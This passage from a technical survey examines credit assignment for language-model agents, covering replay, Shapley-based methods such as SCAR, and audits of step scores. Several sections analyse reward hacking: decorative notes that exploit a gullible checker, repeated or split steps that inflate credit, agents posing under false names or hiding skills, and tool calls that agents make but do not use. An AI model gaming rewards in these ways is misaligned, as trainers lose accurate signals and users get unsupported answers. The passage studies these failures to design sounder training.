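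### What an agent can still exploit

The guarantee for N depends on the restored state, the final reward and the choice of alternatives, including when to run them. If a trainer replays only steps that look important and doesn't correct for this, the note keeps whatever credit the predictor gave it. Surio and colleagues tested a shortcut of this kind. When the alternative search returned the same documents as the original, they assumed the outcomes would tie and skipped the rest of the run. This lowered the average score by 0.6 points. As with the alternatives that depended on the step, the observed harm is lower accuracy, and only argument so far supports the claim that agents would learn to exploit such a gap.

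An imperfectly restored state can favour steps that don't use tools. If the search tool fails in a fifth of replays because its login has expired, the measured value of the lookup drops from 0.9 to 0.8 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), while the value of skipping it stays at 0.4. The lookup still scores higher here, but a search with a smaller benefit might not. This danger is also mostly theoretical so far. Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in about 40,000 restorations, but their agents searched a fixed set of documents. State is much harder to restore when agents use live websites or take actions that can't be undone, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when something outside the record affects what happens next.

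Random changes in a tool are less serious than a faulty restoration. When Surio and colleagues replaced each retrieved passage with probability 0.3, the paired runs became less alike, but TWICE still beat the method with independent luck by 1.7 points. Restoring the tool's real state can also settle cases that can't be settled from the logs. In Zhang's example of the sometimes outdated search tool, a trainer could restore the tool in its outdated state, leave out the refresh, and see whether the run fails.

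A flawed final reward is more dangerous, because replay measures a step's effect on the reward even when the reward is wrong. Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the correctness labels used in training, mostly by marking failures as successes. The score of PCCC-RL on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, almost level with the baseline's 30.1%. This result shows that label errors can hurt performance, but not that an agent learned to exploit them. Random errors shrink the measured benefit of the lookup and leave the note's at 0.

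The note earns credit only when it causes the checker to make an error. Suppose the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten when a confident note accompanies it, and otherwise makes no mistakes. After a lookup, the agent is wrong 10% of the time, so the note raises the measured success rate by 0.01. Without a lookup, the agent is wrong 60% of the time, so the note raises the rate by 0.06. The incentive to write the note is therefore strongest when no evidence supports it. Rosu and Wang trained auditors that learned to exploit a reward in roughly this way, though without replay.

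Learned dependence is a problem even when the alternatives, the state and the reward are all perfect. Replay measures what a step is worth to the agent as it currently behaves, and training changes that behavior. Suppose the museum agent initially writes the note in 95% of trajectories. Nearly all its practice at answering then comes after a note, so it may become better at answering from a note than directly from the page. If its chance of success after a lookup is 0.9 with the note and 0.85 without it, replay correctly scores writing the note 0.05 higher than leaving it out. Training on that score makes the note more common, so the agent gets even less practice without it and the gap may widen.

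The note now raises this agent's chance of success, so it isn't strictly decorative, but an agent with more practice at answering directly would do just as well without it. The credit error is zero throughout, so even a perfect test of the score's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. A small penalty on notes wouldn't necessarily help either, since a penalty of 0.02 is less than the 0.05 the agent loses by omitting the note.

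So far this is an argument and not an observation. There is some evidence that the value of a step shifts as the agent changes. Meng and colleagues measured the credit of 1,200 decisions again after further training, and it had moved by 0.01 on average after one update and 0.04 after eight. They didn't test whether the shifts favoured habitual steps. The high score of the opening phrase in Khandoga and colleagues' example would fit a learned ritual, but the filler tokens could equally explain it. (Agents that optimize directly against a counterfactual check are a separate problem, covered in "Rewarding steps for being used".)

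A trainer could test for a ritual by letting a copy of the agent practice answering without the note, then repeating the replay. If the copy reaches 0.9 without the note, the original agent's dependence on it was only a habit. If the copy stays at 0.85 after plenty of practice, the note probably helps, perhaps by letting the agent reason before it answers.

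## Shapley division of credit among steps

If the museum agent makes the same lookup twice, replay gives each lookup zero credit, even though together they raise the chance of success by 0.5. Shapley division averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added, and it always assigns the full 0.5. This is a fairer measure of the lookups' combined value, but it also rewards the agent for repeating itself.

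### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for players who cooperate and must divide what they earn. A coalition S is any set of players, and v(S) is what that coalition achieves without the others. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after. No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

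- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group, minus the value of the empty coalition if that isn't zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two parts, each player's share is the sum of its shares of the parts.

In the museum example, let the players be the lookup L and the note N, and let v be the chance of a right answer. With or without N, v is 0.9 if L is present and 0.4 if it is not. L raises v by 0.5 whether it is added before or after N, so its Shapley value is 0.5. N adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0.

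If the agent makes the lookup twice, whichever copy joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds 0. Each copy comes first half the time, so each gets 0.25. The dummy axiom doesn't rule out crediting the second copy, because that copy would help if the first were missing.

The shares also depend on what counts as a player. If the trainer made the final answer a player too, with a value of 0 for any coalition that lacks it, L's share would be only 0.25 and the answer's would be 0.65. L's share is smaller in this case because the lookup adds nothing to a coalition without the answer.

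### Leaving out a step that later steps depend on

The formula requires v({N}), the value of a trajectory with the note but without the lookup. But the agent wrote the note after reading the page that the lookup returned. If the note names the birthplace and the trainer deletes only the lookup, the note still contains the answer, as it does under masking, so v({N}) is 0.9 instead of 0.4. The note and the lookup are then interchangeable, and each receives a credit of 0.25.

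Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a better construction for teams of agents. The trainer replays the original run up to the first turn of a removed agent. From there on, removed agents output a baseline, such as nothing, and the others write their messages afresh. If we treat the lookup and the note as two such agents, the note's author has no page to draw on, v({N}) is 0.4, and N earns 0 again. (The proposal is purely theoretical, with no experiments.)

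Another option is to choose players that don't depend on each other's output. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among the blocks of a written procedure that an agent follows. Each coalition is a subset of the blocks in their original order, and the agent attempts the tasks from the start using only those blocks. On three sets of tasks, the Shapley values separated the blocks clearly, whereas removing one block at a time produced many ties. This method identifies which instructions are worth keeping, but not which of the agent's own decisions mattered.

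### SCAR

The best-known use of Shapley values in training language models is *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the text fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each finished response a single score. *SCAR* divides that score among the parts of the response.

A program first cuts the response into units, which are single tokens in very short texts, grammatical phrases in medium ones and whole sentences in long ones. To value a subset of units, the trainer keeps them in place, fills the other positions with blanks and has the reward model score the result. Exact Shapley values for N units would need 2^N scores. Cao and colleagues reduce this to roughly N² with Owen values, a variant for units that belong to groups. The trainer tries different subsets within a unit's own group, but includes or excludes every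 other group as a whole.

Each unit's share then becomes a reward at the unit's last token:

reward at a token = α · (share of the unit ending there) + (1 − α) · (full score, at the last token only)

The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model also applies. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 or 1. In one film review, "powerful" received a credit of +2.2 and "moving" +4.0, while the description of some scenes as "disturbing to sit through" received negative credit.

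SCAR raised the average reward on all three tasks in the paper:

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A higher reward could partly reflect better exploitation of the reward model, which supplied both the training signal and these scores. But separate language model judges also preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time, so at least some of the improvement is real. On summaries, using phrases instead of tokens as units cut the time for 1,000 updates from 48 GPU hours to 7, with similar rewards.

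Cao and colleagues also prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged. By the efficiency axiom, the shares add up to the original score, so every finished response earns the same total as before. The proof is correct about totals, but training may not follow the total, as discussed below.

### Scores for texts that nobody would write

The axioms constrain how the trainer divides v. They don't make v accurate, and most of the texts that SCAR's reward model has to score are full of holes. Suppose the reward model is perfect on complete trajectories but slightly gullible about fragments, so that it gives the note alone 0.6 instead of 0.4. The note then adds 0.2 when it joins first and 0 when it joins after the lookup:

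share of N = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1

L's share falls to 0.4. The shares still add up to 0.5, and all four axioms hold for the values that the reward model supplied. But a decorative note now gets 0.1 of credit it didn't earn, so training would make such notes more common. The reward model's mistake is about a text that the agent never produces, so testing the model on real trajectories wouldn't reveal it.

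A strict checker doesn't solve the problem if the text stays fixed. Once the agent has written the right birthplace in its answer, deleting the lookup from the transcript doesn't make the answer wrong. The checker reads only the answer, so the answer gets all the credit and the lookup gets none. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes partial texts can be scored meaningfully, and that rules which evaluate only final answers may not do this.

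Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, go further and say that standard preference reward models can't score partial responses as SCAR requires. They work on product search, where part of a query is usually still a valid query, and use the quality of the search results as the value. They also allow only coalitions of neighbouring phrases, because a query with its middle missing might make the evaluation unreliable. On fashion searches, their method reached a target quality in about 400 updates, while GRPO needed more than 800.

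The restriction avoids odd fragments, but it violates the symmetry axiom. Suppose a query has three phrases and works only if all three are present. The middle phrase completes the query only when it is added to the two outer ones, but the method never tests that case because the outer two aren't neighbours. By the published formula, the outer two phrases get all the credit and the middle one gets none, even though all three are equally necessary.

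### Running the agent instead of scoring fragments

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates Shapley values by running the agent. It uses them to explain why a run failed, not to train the agent. A coalition S is the set of steps that the method keeps as they were in the original run. The agent decides all the other steps again, and v(S) is the share of the resulting runs that end badly. Unlike SCAR, this method never has to score a text with parts missing.

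Shah samples orders at random instead of trying all of them, and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. The method also reruns each coalition whenever it recurs. Reusing old results would save time but make the estimates look more certain than they are.

To test the method, Shah built an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to divide was 0.91, so each of those two should get 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them and about 0 for the irrelevant step. Shah's simpler method, which reruns everything from a given step onward, overcounts here. If each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun, as the total of 0.91 implies, the simpler method would give them 0.91 and 0.7.

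In the museum example, Shah's method replaces an absent step with the agent's usual behaviour instead of omitting it. With neither step held fixed, the chance of success is therefore 0.65, and L earns its advantage, 0.25. A note that only claims confirmation earns 0, but one that names the birthplace earns 0.125 if the agent trusts it, because the trainer holds the note's wording fixed even when the rerun agent skips the lookup. Rerunning the agent removes errors about fragments, but a fixed step can still carry information from the original run into a rerun where the agent couldn't have had it.

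Shapley division also takes a lot of compute. A trajectory of 64 steps has about 18 quintillion coalitions. Sampling 20 orders with 8 runs per coalition would still take about 10,000 runs to score one trajectory. Liu and colleagues face the same problem with their procedures, and save runs by choosing variants that differ by one block from those already tested. They describe the result as a biased approximation, which is good enough for ranking instructions but riskier for training, where small errors accumulate.

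### Repeating and splitting steps

Now suppose that every coalition has exactly the right value. Take a harder question, about the population of the town where the museum's founder was born. The agent needs one lookup to find the town and another to find its population. It succeeds with both and fails if either is missing, so each lookup earns 1/2 of the credit.

If the agent splits the population lookup into two steps, a search and the opening of a page, there are three necessary steps and each earns 1/3, so the population lookup's combined share rises to 2/3. If the agent instead makes the whole population lookup twice, the town lookup completes the job whenever at least one copy comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. The town lookup therefore earns 2/3 and the copies earn 1/6 each, which lowers the population lookup's combined share to 1/3.

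The shares add up to 1 in all three versions. An agent that takes every step itself therefore can't raise its total by splitting or repeating steps, which is an advantage over scores that add a mark for each correct step. But as with any division of a fixed total, the incentive depends on which shares the trainer credits to each step. The table shows how much more credit a step gets than its alternative. The alternative is answering at once in the first three rows and doing the lookup as a single step in the last.

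| Decision | Step gets its own share | Step gets its own and later shares | Step gets all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the note after a lookup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat the lookup in the original museum question | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Repeat the population lookup | +1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |
| Split the population lookup | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |

Repeating the population lookup lowers the combined share of the two copies, but the decision to repeat still earns 1/6. The loss falls on the first copy, which the agent has already made, so it doesn't count against that decision. The effect on splitting depends even more on which shares each step gets. If each step gets only its own share, training discourages splitting, because the first part earns less than the whole lookup would (1/3 against 1/2). If each step also gets the later shares, training encourages it, because part of the town lookup's share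 moves to a later step.

This matters for SCAR's proof, which covers the sum of all shares and so applies to the last column. Cao and colleagues train with PPO, which ordinarily credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward. In SCAR, later text can also change the rewards for earlier text, since repeating a point lowers the share of the sentence that first made it. The best policy for the total stays the same, but the updates can push the model towards repetition. Cao and colleagues didn't measure repetition. Their film reviews had at most 24 new tokens and their summaries 53, which left little room for it.

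The incentive to repeat the museum lookup shrinks with each copy, because the k-th copy earns 0.5/k. The second earns 0.25 and the tenth 0.05. A penalty of 0.1 per lookup would stop the agent after four or five copies. Under accurate replay, the same penalty would deter even a second copy. Rahman and colleagues' models learned to inflate their step counts under a different formula, but nobody seems to have tested whether Shapley shares lead agents to do the same.

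*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) rewards duplicate suggestions. It trains a model to offer several suggestions at once, where the user benefits from the best one. If m of the K suggestions are right, each right one gets a reward of K/m and each wrong one gets 0. In a set of four, a single right suggestion gets 4. If the model replaces a wrong suggestion with a copy of the right one, both get 2. The copy doesn't help the user any more than the wrong suggestion did, but it gets a higher reward. The prompt asks for distinct suggestions, which should limit this.

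Equal division can also discourage repetition when the players are whole attempts at a problem. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total reward of a group of attempts fixed and gives larger shares to correct answers reached in unusual ways. Suppose three correct attempts are identical and a fourth has nothing in common with them. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, the fourth gets 1.33 and the others get 0.89 each. The model samples the attempts independently, so it can't add an attempt to the group in response to the others.

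The value function can also encourage padding. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share one policy and pool their claims, such as a list of findings. If the value is the share of true findings that the group reports, adding any claim that might be true raises it on average. Under the F1 score, which also penalizes false claims, a claim helps only if its probability of being true exceeds half the current score, or 40% when the score is 0.8. If a false claim lowers the value as much as a true one raises it, the threshold is 50%. Shapley shares pass these incentives on to the agents, so with the first value function, even exact shares would reward an agent for listing guesses.

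### Players with separate rewards

In some teams, the agents are separate players. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a method that gives each agent in a tool-using team its own Shapley-based reward, alongside a shared reward for accuracy and another for tool use. An agent can gain at its teammates' expense, so the fixed total offers much less protection.

Shapley credit can reward an agent for duplicating another agent's work. If a second agent copies the museum lookup, the symmetry axiom requires equal shares, so the copycat earns 0.25 and the first agent drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley credit prevents this sort of competition because duplication earns almost nothing, but that is true when the trainer scores an agent by removing it from the full team, which is a different calculation.

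Economists and computer scientists worked on the problem long before language agents existed. In 2005, Yokoo, Conitzer, Sandholm, Ohta and Iwasaki showed that the Shapley value can be manipulated in three ways where nobody can verify identities, as on the internet: one participant can pose as several (false names), several can pose as one, and a participant can hide some of its skills.

Copying is a version of the false-name trick. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) work out when it benefits a player. They consider games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less to a larger coalition, and assume that extra copies of a player add nothing once one is present. Under Shapley division, a player who copies itself never loses and usually gains. In one of their examples, a single copy raises a player's total from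 2 to 7/3. More copies keep raising the total towards what the player could have earned alone.

Suppose two search agents can each find the founder's birthplace, so each earns 0.25. If one registers a second identity, the credit is split equally among three players, so the cheating agent collects 1/3 and the honest agent 1/6. With enough identities, the cheating agent collects nearly the whole 0.5.

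The incentives reverse when players need each other. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with the same numbers as the duplicated population lookup. One agent has an essential skill, and another has two interchangeable skills, either of which completes the job. The second agent earns 1/3 if it declares both skills and 1/2 if it hides one. An agent with a backup source would therefore do better to hide it, even though the team would be more reliable if it knew about the backup. By contrast, splitting one necessary contribution between two false names raises its owner's total from 1/2 to 2/3.

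Ohta and colleagues assign payoffs to skills instead of identities, so agents gain nothing by using false names or colluding. Hiding skills is harder to prevent. They prove that no efficient rule can both give nothing to a skill that is useless in the current group and make hiding skills unprofitable. Their revised rule gives up some of the axioms. It calculates Shapley values once for the full list of possible skills, then divides each group's payoff in proportion to them. In the example, the second agent still gets 1/3 for declaring both skills, but only 1/5 for declaring one.

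This requires a list of all possible skills and the value of every combination. A language agent can write almost any step, so no trainer could draw up such a list. The rules that Han and colleagues found to be safe against copying don't need the list. One of these rules is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. Under this rule, a player's first copy leaves the player's total unchanged, and further copies lower it. Han and colleagues also construct a "Robust Shapley value" that gives less weight to small coalitions. It gives up efficiency, so it may leave some of the earnings undistributed.

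These rules protect against a player who collects the earnings of all its copies, but they don't remove the incentive for a single agent whose training credits each step separately. Under the Banzhaf value, the museum agent's second lookup still earns 0.25, the average of the 0.5 it adds without the first lookup and the 0 it adds with the first. Among the rules that Han and colleagues compare, the only one that gives the second lookup nothing is the rule that scores a player by how much the full group's value drops when that player is removed.

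## Do the scores find the steps that mattered?

We know what each step contributes in the museum example because its probabilities are invented. For a real agent, the closest substitute is replay. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026, not the Zhang who wrote the survey) used replay to check an HCAPO-style likelihood score and a judge.

### The ALFWorld audit

A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 50 of ALFWorld's household tasks. At each of 2,034 steps, Zhang tried to draw four alternative actions from the same model, and succeeded at 1,768 steps. The model then continued to the end three times from the original action and three times from each alternative. A step's measured contribution is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives.

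The likelihood score followed HCAPO's formula, with the run's outcome added to the prompt. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, also received the outcome. It gave 1 to a correct step, 0 to a flawed or redundant one, and −1 to at most one step that it judged mainly responsible for the run going off course.

For each trajectory, Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured contributions. The correlation is 1 if the steps are in the same order under both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.114 for the judge and 0.019 for the likelihood score.

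In the August 2026 version of the paper, Zhang concluded that no tested signal did better than chance at identifying the steps that mattered. The October revision narrows that conclusion, reporting a modest alignment for the judge and leaving the likelihood score unresolved. Both versions report the same two correlations but compare them with chance differently.

In August, Zhang shuffled each trajectory's scores once and found that the confidence intervals for the real and shuffled scores overlapped for both signals. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, and a single shuffle can fit well by chance. For the October version, Zhang shuffled the scores 10,000 times, only among steps with a replay result, and counted how often the shuffled scores did as well as the real ones. After adjustment for testing two signals, the p-value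 was 0.0024 for the judge and 0.31 for the likelihood score.

The later reading is more reliable. The judge's marks contain some information about which steps mattered, but part of that information may reflect only the type of action or how late in the run the step came.

The likelihood score has a median rank correlation of 0.863 with the model's fluency, meaning how probable the model found its own action. The measured contributions have no detectable correlation with fluency (−0.027). The August version gave the first figure as 0.75, which is actually the correlation between fluency and the gap between credit and measured contribution.

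This fits the flaw described earlier. HCAPO leaves out the step's ordinary probability, so it favours predictable text. In one run, the agent kept picking up the same cloth from the same toilet, almost certain of its choice each time. Two of these steps scored 1.14, close to the maximum, although their contributions measured by replay were −0.17 and +0.25. In October, Zhang cautioned that likelihood is part of the score's formula, so a strong correlation with fluency doesn't prove that the score contains no information about contribution.

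Zhang also withdrew a claim that few steps contribute to the outcome. In August, Zhang had measured a nonzero effect for only 30.5% of steps. But with 15 runs per step across five actions, the measured effect is zero only if the original action accounts for exactly a fifth of the successes. If only one run succeeds, the result can't be zero, even when all five actions are equally good. Assigning the observed successes to actions at random would produce about 537 nonzero results, close to the 540 Zhang found.

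### How reliable is the yardstick?

The agent succeeded in only about 12% of the replay runs, and at 1,184 of the 1,768 steps all 15 runs failed. With only three runs on one side of the comparison and twelve on the other, the true success rates at those steps could still differ by as much as 63 percentage points. Zhang could distinguish the effect from zero at only 24 steps.

For the October version, Zhang therefore remeasured 172 steps from 43 of the trajectories, using two replay banks. For each step, each bank contains 16 runs of the original action and 16 of each alternative, which makes 27,520 runs in total. The banks agree fairly well on the size of the effects (Pearson correlation 0.736) but much less on the ranking of the steps (Spearman correlation 0.330).

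A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation. The rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of the many steps with effects near zero, and that order is mostly noise. Even with 16 runs per action, Zhang could distinguish only three of the 172 effects in the second bank from zero. Agreement was better within trajectories, where 103 of the 150 pairs of steps that weren't tied in either bank had the same order in both.

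The original measurements, with three runs per action, had a rank correlation of 0.063 with the second bank, so even a very good score could have correlated poorly with them. In Zhang's simulations, a score with a true rank correlation of about 0.25 had a measured correlation of about 0.12, close to the judge's 0.114. The judge's result is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems, though the simulations don't establish its true correlation.

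Measured against the second bank, the median was 0.775 for the judge (interval 0 to 0.775) and 0.200 for the likelihood score (interval −0.316 to 0.600). These medians come from only 13 and 23 trajectories, respectively, because the others had too many ties.

The audit also tests the likelihood score mostly outside its intended use, since 30 of the 43 trajectories in the second study had failed and HCAPO gives no hindsight credit to failed trajectories. The audit's judge read one trajectory at a time. The judges in Jung and colleagues' test compared a success with failures of the same task, and most of the segments they picked had a positive measured effect.

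### Rerunning failures from the step that scored worst

A score that ranks steps poorly might still help repair failed runs. For each of the 30 failures, Zhang took the lowest-scoring of the four measured steps, chose the alternative that had done best in the first bank, and looked up its success rate in the second.

With the likelihood score, this succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the same procedure at a randomly chosen step and 1.7% for rerunning the original action at the step the score selected. The advantage over random choice is 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), so it is unclear whether the score finds mistakes better than chance. The gain over rerunning is larger, at 8.54 points (0.6 to 20.6), but it doesn't test the choice of step because both attempts used the same one. The judge's advantage over random choice was similar to the likelihood score's, at 3.54 points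 (0.0 to 9.0).

Zhang splits the 8.54 points into three parts. Taking the best alternative at an average step gains 3.75 points over the original action. Another 2.45 points come from the original action doing unusually badly at the chosen steps, which lowers the baseline. Only the remaining 2.34 points come from choosing steps where the alternative did better than average.

Including the outcome in the scoring prompt didn't detectably help either. When Zhang removed it, the procedure chose a different step in 7 of the 30 failures, but the success rate stayed at 10.2%. In a new test that allowed any eligible step, the procedure succeeded 6.5% of the time with the outcome and 7.3% without it, again an unresolved difference.

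Zhang compared the same two versions of the score in a short training test, which gave six more updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 140 updates of GRPO training. The version with the outcome was ahead by two tasks out of 128 (1.56 points) after three updates and behind by the same margin after six. Only 7 of its 96 groups contained both successes and failures, so the score had little chance to have an effect. Each version was trained only once, and both finished below their starting level, as did a version without any step score. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about what hindsight would do over a full training run.

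### Spreading credit instead of locating it

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding the decisive step is often the wrong aim. Its main experiment uses a simulated shop where an agent handles requests such as exchanging an item. The agent must look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can change the database.

A checker compares the final database with the correct one. Lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of runs a score based on measured progress gives all the credit to a single step, the final change, even though success takes a chain of five to eight tool calls.

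Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of attempts and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on it, with one update each. Some copies learned from a success-or-failure reward, and others from a graded reward for partly correct databases. The copies with the graded reward differed only in how the trainer distributed each attempt's credit across its steps.

| Training | Required database changes made correctly |
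|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Success-or-failure reward, same credit for every step | 48.4% |
| Graded reward, same credit for every step | 56.3% |
| Graded reward, credit on the steps that made progress | 51.0% |
| Graded reward, credit on random steps (four seeds instead of five) | 51.3% |

Crediting the steps with measured progress worked no better than crediting random steps. On a second benchmark, where the checker runs after every turn, both versions again did about equally badly, scoring 3.6 and 3.4 points below uniform credit.

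The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because uniform credit gives every step the full amount while the concentrated versions divide it. Zhou and colleagues limited the size of each update, which reduces this problem, and then ran a test with the total credit held fixed. Putting the credit on one step scored 4.8 points lower than spreading it equally over all turns, and putting it on about three steps scored 1.7 points lower. Covering every tool call scored 1.0 point higher, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The number of steps that receive credit therefore matters in itself. Giving every step the full amount added another 3.3 points, so total credit matters too.

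The museum example suggests why. If all the credit goes to the final answer, doing the lookup L and skipping it both earn 0, so the agent has no reason to learn the lookup. A progress score of this kind misses steps that the task needs, so its failure isn't evidence against crediting steps accurately. Surio and colleagues' replay method, which measures each step's effect, trained better agents than GRPO did.

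Zhou and colleagues accept that targeting can work. In their artificial task, targeted credit overtook uniform credit once the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps. They estimate that it can verify about 15% of them in the shop and 40% in the second benchmark. But in a small test with four seeds, they used extra information to credit the lookups known to be relevant and still found no robust advantage over uniform credit.

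This is limited reassurance about decorative steps. Uniform credit gives the note N the same credit as the lookup, and Zhou and colleagues measured task success, but not whether the agent padded its trajectories. Their real-model results also cover only the first update, before the agent can develop a habit of padding.

Their most useful suggestion is to train a second agent with the same amounts of credit assigned to random steps, as a check on any claim that a score helps by finding the right steps. If both agents improve equally, the choice of steps didn't cause the improvement.

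### When a step's contribution can be identified

In the survey, Zhang proves that replay gives an unbiased estimate of a step's contribution if it restores the complete situation before the step. The original step and the alternative must then continue under the same policy, time limit, checker and rules for randomness. The contribution is

contribution = E[outcome after the step − outcome after the alternative | same situation]

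Whether the scores find the steps that mattered depends on which alternatives the researcher compares them with, and this affects how to read the ALFWorld audit. Suppose an agent takes step X 90% of the time, with a success rate of 0.9 after X and 0.4 otherwise. It takes step Y half the time, with a success rate of 0.9 after Y and 0.6 otherwise. X contributes more than Y when each step is compared with its alternatives (0.5 against 0.3), but less when each is compared with the agent's usual behaviour, which gives X an advantage of 0.05 and Y an advantage of 0.15.

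The audit averages over four alternatives with equal weight, so it would rank X first, but the exact hindsight ratio would rank Y first, at 1.2 against 1.06 for X. So even a perfect likelihood score could do badly in the audit.

Without replay, the requirements are stricter. The record must include everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and the agent must sometimes take each option in the same situation. The example of the search tool that was secretly out of date half the time meets neither requirement. Likelihood scores and judges' marks are therefore predictions of a step's contribution until someone checks them against replay or a comparison that meets both requirements.

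Replay needs checking because feeding an agent its old transcript doesn't restore the hidden state of the model or its tools. The survey recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary by chance. The ALFWorld audit repeated the original actions, and Zhang found no mismatches when restoring the environment in 20,538 runs.

The survey also examines 42 methods in detail. Of these, 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, and 19 address the difficulty of replaying them. Its audit of reporting covers what each method was compared with, whether the computing budgets matched, and how the paper handled uncertainty, overhead and replay. Zhang doesn't rank the methods by their published results because the experiments differ too much.

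### Why a weakly aligned score can come with a large gain

Tan and colleagues reported that HCAPO beat GRPO by about 14 points on ALFWorld. The audit found no detectable alignment between an HCAPO-style score and replay in the same environment. Noise in the replay measurements and the many failed trajectories may partly explain this conflict, but other explanations are possible.

First, as Zhang points out, a score can rank steps wrongly and still train the agent correctly. Suppose the museum lookup's credit equals its advantage, 0.25. At the next decision, the score adds 0.4 to both options, so writing the note and leaving it out each get 0.4. The note now outranks the lookup, but the extra 0.4 is a history term, so it cancels out of the average update.

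A small credit error can leave the ranking of steps right and still teach the agent to write decorative notes, so a rank correlation across a trajectory can't show whether a score rewards decorative steps. To test that, a researcher would have to score both writing the note and omitting it at the same point, then compare the difference in scores with the difference in outcomes under replay. The audit scored only the actions the agent took, so it didn't make this comparison.

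The gains may also come from a denser signal. In the shop experiment, the success-or-failure reward varied within about 65% of groups, compared with 90% for the graded reward. Zhou and colleagues found that a version of the graded reward with only three levels kept 96% of its advantage. A denser signal could therefore explain much of the gain from methods that reward partial progress, such as TRCA. It explains less of the gain from HCAPO, which adds no signal when every attempt fails. When every attempt succeeds, HCAPO adds a signal, but part of it comes from the discount, which favours shorter runs whether or not the hindsight score is any good.

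Uneven credit might also act as regularization, meaning that it helps by disturbing training in a way that keeps the model from fitting its own attempts too closely. Shuffled scores should then help about as much as real ones. Zhang tested this in an earlier training experiment with seven versions, three runs each:

| Credit used in training | Success on 128 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.2% |
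| Outcome only | 44.0% |
| Likelihood score | 37.0% |
| Likelihood score, shuffled | 39.3% |
| Judge | 44.5% |
| Judge, shuffled | 40.9% |

None of the planned comparisons was conclusive. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect ranged from roughly 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison. The experiment doesn't support regularization as an explanation for gains, but it also produced no clear gain to explain. Khandoga and colleagues' result on maths problems counts against that explanation, because all three models did worse with reversed weights than with uniform credit.

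The scores can also change how much the model trains. In Zhang's experiment, steps with zero credit dropped out of the training data, so the number of weight updates per round ranged from 8 to 112 under the same budget. In August, Zhang said this fully explained the differences between the trained models, but he dropped the claim from the October version because no comparison held the amount of training fixed. This explanation seems unlikely for HCAPO, which adds its corrections to the usual GRPO credit and so rarely leaves a step with zero credit.

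Keeping the GRPO credit probably explains why a poor hindsight score needn't do much harm. Every step of a successful run still gets its ordinary share, so the lookups that Zhou and colleagues' progress score missed keep their credit. But keeping the GRPO credit doesn't explain an improvement over GRPO.

Some of that improvement may come from the choice of baseline, since HCAPO beat another published GRPO result by only about 8 points. A full-length HCAPO run with the hindsight scores shuffled within each trajectory would show how much of the remaining gain depends on crediting the right steps.

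## Tool calls that agents make but do not use

The most direct evidence of decorative steps comes from agents that answer questions about images. These agents can crop and zoom in on part of an image before answering. A researcher can swap the crop for an unrelated one and see whether the answer changes.

### Crops that miss the object

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents at least crop the right part of the image. They used V*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which includes much larger images. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether any of the agent's crops clearly showed something the question mentioned. The table gives percentages of all questions for four models of about 7 billion parameters.

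| Model | V*: right | V*: right, with a crop showing the object | HR-Bench 8K: right | HR-Bench 8K: right, with a crop showing the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

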